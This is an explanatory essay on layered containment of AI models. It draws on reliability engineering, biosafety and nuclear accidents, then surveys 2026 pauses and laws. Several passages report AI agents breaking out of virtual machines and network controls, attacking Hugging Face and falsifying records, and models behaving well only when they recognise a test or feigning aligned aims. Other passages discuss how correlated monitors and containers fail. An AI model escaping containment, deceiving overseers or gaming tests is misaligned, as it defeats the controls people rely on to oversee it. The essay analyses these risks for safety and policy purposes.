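OpenAI and Anthropic both surround their models with several barriers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Engineers who design chemical plants and nuclear reactors have had to work out how much protection each layer adds.

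### Multiplying the failures

In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand defines a layer of protection as an independent mechanism that reduces risk. The layers in a chemical plant might include an alarm with a set response for the operator, a valve that releases excess pressure and a system that drenches a fire. Any calculation of their combined reliability depends heavily on whether they are in fact independent.

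Suppose three barriers stand between an AI agent and the internet, and each fails once in 100 demands. A demand is any occasion when the barrier has to work, such as an attempt to open a forbidden connection. If the failures are independent, one barrier's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The chance that all three fail on the same demand is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Over 100,000 demands the laboratory should expect 0.1 failures, so it will probably see none.

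Now suppose that 10 per cent of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. This is a common-cause failure. To estimate its effect, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which splits each barrier's failure rate into a shared part and a separate part. Here the shared part is 0.001 and the separate part is 0.009, so the chance that all three fail is

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001

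or about one in a thousand. The laboratory should now expect about 100 failures in 100,000 demands. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of barriers.

| Barriers | Expected failures in 100,000 demands, if independent | If 10 per cent of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 108 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 100 |

When the barriers share a cause of failure, the second still prevents about nine failures in ten. The third prevents only eight of the remaining 108, and a fourth of the same kind prevents almost none of the remaining 100. A fourth barrier of a different kind would cut those 100 failures to about 10, even if it failed one time in ten, provided that it never failed for the same reasons as the others.

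### Why barriers fail together

The nuclear industry has led the study of common-cause failures. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 American reactor safety study. Rausand's definition in *Risk Assessment* requires both a shared cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever connects that cause to several parts of the system.

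Suppose the firm in Leeds keeps one list of the folders its invoice agent may open, and somebody adds the payroll folder by mistake. If the sandbox, the file server and the monitoring software all read that list, all three will allow the agent into the payroll folder. The mistake is the cause of the failure, and the shared list is the coupling factor that spreads it to all three barriers. Three separate lists would remove the coupling, but people would make more typing mistakes. In the tests that Irregular built in 2026, one misunderstanding left a connection open while Claude's instructions said there was none. This weakened both the isolation and the model's own restraint.

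Barriers can also fail together when one AI monitors another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research comparing many pairs of models, which found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A monitor of the same type as the model it watches may therefore miss the actions that the model wrongly classifies as acceptable.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The paper also compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques, all of which train a model on feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. A very large or sudden jump in capability might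 defeat most of the seven techniques.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers alignment rather than containment. But capability is an obvious common cause of failure for containers too, because a system that is good at finding faults in one piece of software will probably be good at finding them in the next. In July 2026, one OpenAI agent defeated both its virtual machine and the network controls. Multiplying the failure rates of those barriers would have greatly underestimated the chance of this.

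The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using multiple independent and overlapping layers, but warns that they are unlikely to be enough on their own. Making the layers independent is harder than adding more of them, because a laboratory has to search for causes of failure that a new barrier shares with the old ones.

### What testing can show

These calculations need failure rates, which nobody has for a new AI system. The laboratory can run tests and count the failures. Suppose it runs 1,000 independent tests and the container holds every time.

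The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3 per cent, the chance of 1,000 runs without a failure would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The laboratory can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.3 per cent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of runs without a failure. A rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean about 300 failures in 100,000 runs.

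This test also can't reliably distinguish independent barriers from coupled ones. The three barriers with a common cause fail together about once in a thousand demands, so they would pass a test of 1,000 demands more than a third of the time. To show that failures are as rare as one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million demands without a failure.

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) mentions the space shuttle, which worked on its first flight and failed on its 25th. After 24 successful flights, the same calculation would have ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent.

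The runs must also be independent. If the laboratory repeats ten tasks a hundred times each, and every repetition of a task goes the same way, it has effectively carried out only ten tests. Ten tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

The upper limit also applies only to the model and conditions in the test. When a more capable model goes into the same container, the laboratory has no clean runs for it. The old results may still show that the equipment works and that the settings were correct. But the new model might quickly find a fault that the old one missed in 1,000 attempts, and no formula converts the old limit into a new one. The laboratory would therefore have to test each new model.

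A model that can recognise a test causes a different problem, because the calculation is valid only if the test runs are a random sample of future runs. A model that breaks out in 1 per cent of real jobs, but never when it recognises a test, would pass a million recognisable tests and then break out about 1,000 times in 100,000 real jobs. Turchin expects that an advanced AI could often recognise a simulation and behave well in it, and Dung and Mai cite tentative experimental evidence that models may pretend to share their developers' aims. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, which may have happened when some of Anthropic's models recognised a simulation and acted harmfully in it.

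### Laboratories that hold dangerous germs

Biologists have practised layered containment for decades. Their laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, a scheme that some proposals for regulating AI would copy. Each level adds to the controls of the level below, according to ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a US government guide. The controls include equipment, rules about access and training, and how staff work.

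Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* explains that at biosafety level 1, trained staff handle germs that pose little danger, usually on open benches, and that level 2 is for moderate hazards. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes level 3 laboratories as physically separate from other work, with airlocks, filtered air and lower air pressure than outside, so that air leaks in rather than out. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola and Marburg. Staff there may work in protective suits, and air from the suit area passes through two sets of filters in a row, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biosafety Level 4 Labs and BSL Information*. The second set helps if the first has a random hole, but not if the same technician fitted both badly.

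Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and media reports. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, with 51 pathogens. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or inadequate training, caused 69.3 per cent of the infections, and needle injuries another 7.4 per cent.

They also found 16 accidental escapes, 12 of which reached the environment outside the laboratory. Procedural errors caused ten, and an engineering failure caused one, when foot-and-mouth virus leaked from damaged drains at Pirbright in England in 2007. The other five had no stated cause. In the largest escape, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease.

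Most of the infections are weak evidence about high-containment laboratories (levels 3 and 4). About 81 per cent involved pathogens in a group that rarely causes serious disease, and half involved a single type of salmonella, mainly in teaching and clinical laboratories. The escapes are more relevant, since 13 of the 16 involved pathogens from the two most dangerous groups.

The 69 per cent is also a share of published reports, not of all accidents. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) says that few countries require laboratories to report accidents and the published cases greatly understate the problem. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to 2024, counted 712 infections and concluded that most causes are unknown or under-reported. Nobody can turn these counts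 into a worldwide failure rate, because even the number of level 4 laboratories is uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues report published estimates ranging from 43 to 110.

Most laboratory accidents reported to authorities do not lead to an infection. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports to the US Centers for Disease Control between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of those people died or infected anyone else. In Canada, 96.6 per cent of the 1,058 people involved in exposure incidents between 2016 and 2024 did not develop an infection, according to Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. Later barriers, such as protective clothing or prompt treatment, probably prevented some infections, though many exposures would have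 been harmless anyway.

There is also some evidence that stricter containment works. In *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 incidents and found that higher-containment facilities had lower odds of bad outcomes, after adjusting for other differences such as the type of pathogen.

Poor management can still weaken every barrier in a laboratory at once. In 2003 someone caught SARS in a Singapore laboratory, where a sample of West Nile virus had become contaminated with the SARS virus. Garbuglia and colleagues list poor training, poor record-keeping, faulty equipment and air-filter problems there. An AI laboratory in a hurry could have a similar combination of faults.

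But a pathogen does not plan its escape, so if a technician leaves a door open, a virus gets out only if air or a person happens to carry it through. For it to pass several barriers, their failures have to coincide by chance, so multiplying their failure rates makes some sense. An AI pursuing a goal outside its containment may test every barrier, keep track of which ones failed and wait for the next mistake. Human error at the rate that biologists tolerate could therefore be much more dangerous around a capable AI.

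### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to an accident that melted about half the reactor's core. The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, by the management researcher Akhil Bhardwaj, attributes the accident to badly designed instruments and alarms and to poor emergency training, which means that several barriers failed.

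The last barrier, the containment building, stayed intact and kept in almost all the radioactive material, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission estimates that the roughly two million people living nearby received an average extra dose of only about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The building was a good last barrier partly because it had so little in common with the others; for example, its strength did not depend on an operator reading an instrument correctly.

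The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Nuclear Incidents* says that one would have greatly reduced the severity of the accident. This is plausible, but comparing the two accidents doesn't isolate the effect of a building, because the reactors differed in other ways. Turchin notes that Chernobyl also lacked a design feature that limits a runaway reaction, that its emergency rods at first made the reaction stronger, and that its emergency generators were off. The accident happened during a simulated emergency, which shows that a safety test can itself be dangerous.

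Engineers can calculate how much heat and pressure a reactor core may produce, and publishing the strength of the walls won't change how the uranium behaves. An AI model, however, may learn about its safeguards from its training text, and it can look for more information about them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

After a breach, radioactive contamination weakens with distance and time, but Turchin points out that an escaped AI could become stronger as it acquires more resources. Bhardwaj adds that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than model weights. Because model weights can be copied, there is also no obvious equivalent of a 30-kilometre exclusion zone for them.

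### Turchin's four levels

Turchin nevertheless uses the nuclear plant as the model for an AI container. He gathered more than 50 ideas from the literature on confinement and arranged them in four levels:

1. The AI's design makes it fail safely, for example by halting when something goes wrong.
2. Limits on its abilities keep it from improving itself, and circuit breakers stop it if it turns against its owners.
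3. A box isolates it from the outside world.
4. Measures outside the box try to stop an AI that has escaped.

Turchin considers the second level the most important. A reactor's safety system detects a rise in neutrons early and stops the reaction before it can damage the controls. He wants developers to catch an AI similarly early, after it has decided to act against them but before it has learned to hide the decision. He gives the box itself only about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hostile AI, because by then the earlier levels have failed. Some ideas for the fourth level are highly speculative, such as "philosophical landmines", which are logical paradoxes that might make an AI stall.

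If four independent levels each fail one time in ten, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. Turchin also considers about 30 separate measures that each fail nine times in ten. All 30 would fail together about 4.2 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042), so a large number of poor barriers could together form a good one.

These rates are assumptions, and the result depends on the measures being independent. If the 30 overlapped so much that they gave only as much protection as ten independent ones, the chance of total failure would rise to 35 per cent. Turchin acknowledges an objection from Yudkowsky, who distrusts multiplying many small probabilities in this way. One reason may be that a sufficiently capable agent will get through every measure or find a route that avoids them all.

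The levels may also share a blind spot. They mostly guard against an AI that rebels, and Turchin concedes that they would miss harm that develops slowly from apparently good work. He borrows an example from the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which an AI solves an ecological problem by changing the recipe for toothpaste so that people have fewer children.

Turchin accepts that his container would not hold a superintelligence, but claims it could work for an AI of roughly human ability and help keep that AI from becoming superintelligent. He guesses that the container would be safe up to about the level of ten people working together, and thinks an AI equal to more than 1,000 people would break most of the defences. Even his claim about human-level AI calls for caution, because in 2026 agents far below superintelligence got past several barriers, though those barriers were much less elaborate than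 the ones he proposes.

He also wants people to limit how often they use the system, since even a small risk adds up. If each use carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of getting through a given number of uses safely is:

| Uses | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% |

A thousand uses might be plenty for an oracle that answers a few important questions, but the invoice agent, at 10,000 actions a day, would use them up in under two and a half hours. Turchin therefore advises saving the most capable system for problems that need it. For example, people could ask it once to write a simpler program that searches for new drugs, then run that program as often as they liked. Somebody would still have to check that the program was safe.

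The 1-in-10,000 figure would be hard to confirm. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, thirty times as many uses as in Turchin's example. Every run of the full system would also carry the risk being measured. Turchin recommends testing less intelligent systems instead, which is safer, but the results would apply to a different AI from the one people meant to use.

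## What does strict containment cost, and who requires it?

Limiting how often people use an AI, as Turchin recommends, also limits how much good it can do them. Other strict forms of containment have the same drawback. An AI is useful because it acts on the world, directly or through people who follow its advice, so a developer who closes one of its channels gives up the work it could have done through that channel.

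Closing some channels doesn't make an agent less useful. The invoice agent in Leeds doesn't need the web, so the firm loses nothing by cutting off its web access, but the agent wouldn't be worth paying for without access to the invoices.

### Three systems behind an air gap

Suppose developers put three systems behind an air gap, and staff carry data in and out on disks. The systems are a research model that searches a stored collection of molecules for possible drugs, a coding agent that works inside one company's network, and a public assistant that can search the web.

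Strict containment makes the research model only slightly less useful. Its data is already in the building, and chemists may spend weeks testing each molecule it suggests, so waiting a day for the disk hardly matters.

The coding agent can do much of its work on a disconnected copy of the company's programs, but some faults appear only on the live system. If fixing one takes eight attempts of five minutes each, the agent finishes in 40 minutes when connected, but needs four working days if staff carry its work to the live system twice a day. The agent also needs software libraries written by outsiders, and the channel that brings them in is risky, as OpenAI's July incident showed.

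The public assistant loses everything, because its users reach it over the internet.

| System | What an air gap takes away | A milder restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Offline research model | New papers, and the ability to order experiments | Staff bring in new papers every week |
| Coding agent on a company network | Outside software, and quick tests on the live system | A local store of checked software and a realistic test copy |
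| Public assistant with web access | All its users | A chat service that can't open web pages or buy anything |

With the milder restriction, the assistant could still explain a tax rule or draft a letter, but it couldn't look up today's train times.

The most widely used systems are therefore the most expensive to isolate. A model in training has no customers yet, which helps explain why OpenAI could ban live internet access during training while selling agents that use the web.

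### What the pauses of 2026 cost

During OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026, some staff were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, according to Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September and resumed training in October. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause.

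Releases slowed as well. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company says safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training slow releases.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and reassigned engineers to alignment and security. While these evaluations are stopped, the company learns less about what its models can do. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

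Containment didn't cause all of this lost time. Anthropic used its six weeks to improve alignment as well as security, and OpenAI's standards for releasing a model cover more than containment. The delays also have to be weighed against the consequences of another break-in. OpenAI's July incident led to an investigation, a rebuilt research network and a lawsuit from California.

The largest cost may come from models that companies have built but can't sell. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones, and that employees doubt the companies can release them safely. The claims come from unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't check how large the gap in capability is.

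### Falling behind a rival

A laboratory that delays a model by six weeks gives its rival a six-week lead, and may lose some customers to it, unless the rival delays for just as long. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to wait for the other to slow down first, even if both would prefer to slow down together.

Anthropic changed its main safety promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

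This change is defensible, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the most advanced AI will come from a less careful one. But when the race is close, the new condition releases a developer from its promise to pause, and that is also when it is most tempted to cut corners. Suppose two laboratories adopt the same policy and both count six months as a significant lead. If they are two months apart, neither has to pause, however poor its safeguards are.

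Despite competition, OpenAI paused and Anthropic delayed a model in 2026 without any law requiring them to. However, both acted after serious incidents, and the delays they have described lasted only weeks. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

OpenAI wants common standards so that a cautious developer doesn't fall behind its competitors. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A shared limit would remove the disadvantage of being the first to hold back, provided that every serious competitor kept to it and somebody could verify that they did.

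### What the law requires

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds references to loss of control in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress. These texts mostly leave the choice of barriers to developers.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter for containment because several of the 2026 incidents involved models that nobody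 outside the company could use yet.

California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a developer could weaken a commitment, as Anthropic did in February, without breaking the law.

Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They argue that AI changes so fast that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

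The current reporting rule has a large gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without hurting anyone, so that clause would not have covered the attack. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the records that OpenAI's agents falsified would qualify.

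California Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended in November that the state widen the reporting rule and shorten the deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations aren't binding and need legislation.

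A shorter deadline helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours saves at most 13 days, whereas one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. A duty to keep reliable logs and search them regularly might uncover more incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired both this act and a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315.

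The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary European code of practice, or it can find another way. Companies that sign the code must assess four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

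The code is also the most specific of these texts about containment. It calls on developers to protect a model's weights from insiders, including the model itself, which might copy its own weights or sabotage the work. The protections it lists include sandboxes and virtual machines.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks for on loss of control | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Binding | A published framework, which the developer must follow | 15 days, or 24 hours in immediate danger |
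| RAISE Act, New York | Binding from January 2027 | An approach similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with binding duties | Risk assessment, and protection of the weights even from the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety checks by internal and external auditors | No legal duty |

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

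Companies have also made promises individually. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One common element is a capability threshold, which each company sets for itself. It is the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

A coalition of campaign groups objected to this reliance on goodwill in a September letter to the US Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The letter argues that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow. The groups want the government to set enforceable standards and require independent audits. However, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that paid auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's panel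 suggests that state officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

### A hazard scale for AI

In most of these schemes, developers decide how dangerous their own models are and what precautions the models need. A US proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have the government decide how dangerous a model is. The document names no author and has no bill number, so it is a policy outline with no legal force.

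Under the outline, federal agencies would agree on AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, much as examiners already do at large banks. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to meet standards like those for weapons, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

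The two models for the scale are biosafety levels and the US Department of Energy's system for nuclear facilities. The Department's system sorts facilities by whether serious consequences could spread beyond the site, across the site or only close to the source. The category depends largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which engineers can measure before anything goes wrong.

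The argument for AI hazard levels is that they would settle in advance what a developer has to do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) says that risk tiers provide definite thresholds for stronger precautions and force people to decide how much risk they will accept. Levels would also limit the burden of containment, because an invoice agent with modest abilities could stay in an ordinary sandbox, and only the most dangerous models would need the isolation that makes a system hard to use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, makes the same point by saying that nobody would test nuclear reactors in the same category as sandwiches.

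Fixed levels might also reduce competitive pressure. If every laboratory with a model at a given level had to isolate it, none would fall behind its American rivals by doing so. The scheme would not cover foreign developers unless their governments joined it.

The main difficulty is measurement, because AI has no equivalent of weighing uranium. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a separate OpenAI blueprint for federal rules, says that the necessary evaluation methods and measures of loss of control don't yet exist and will take years to build. The same criticism applies to the hazard levels, so six months looks very short.

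Anthropic has already tried something similar with its AI Safety Levels. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) found the first version's levels too open-ended and its numerical thresholds poorly justified. She also warned that several models together might cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. A scale that rated one agent at a time could have missed the danger in July 2026, when about 700 agents joined the same attack.

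The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion illustrate her point about thresholds. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors used them to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack because some AI laws already contained them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Using the same figures makes laws easier to compare, but it doesn't make the figures a better measure of danger.

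A wrong rating could be worse than none. If examiners assigned a dangerous model a low containment level, its developer could truthfully say that it had taken every required precaution. Examiners could instead start each new model at a strict level and lower it only after convincing tests. Developers would then pay for isolation that some models didn't need, and a model that behaved well only during tests might still receive too low a rating.

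### Would strict rules favour the biggest companies?

Strict rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose examiners, secure rooms and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1 per cent for one earning $20 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed rules for the industry, which adds to the suspicion that they would benefit from such rules.

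Their proposals aren't necessarily self-serving, since some would exempt small developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill based on its own framework. The rules would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would exempt less advanced models built by start-ups and universities. A limit on capability, like the one OpenAI proposed, could even help smaller rivals catch up, because the leaders would reach it first.

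The Future of Life Institute goes further and claims that tiered rules would drive companies to innovate. They might, but the claim needs evidence.

Exempting small companies creates a different problem, because a small company can run a dangerous model. Casper expects most of the danger from AI-enabled terrorism to come from poorly safeguarded models and from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Rules based on a model's hazard level would address this better than a revenue threshold, but a small developer with a dangerous model would then have to pay for strict isolation.

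Having many different rules may also favour large companies, which can afford more lawyers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating, and wants one federal law to override them. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including some on incident reporting. The campaign groups that wrote to the Senate want a federal minimum that states may exceed. A single federal law would be simpler, but a weak one could replace binding state duties with less demanding ones.

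Under Anthropic's draft, to stop a model the government would have to ask a federal judge and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. On 30 November Amodei outlined broader ideas, including risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

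Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and Trump will still be president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on the most advanced models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.
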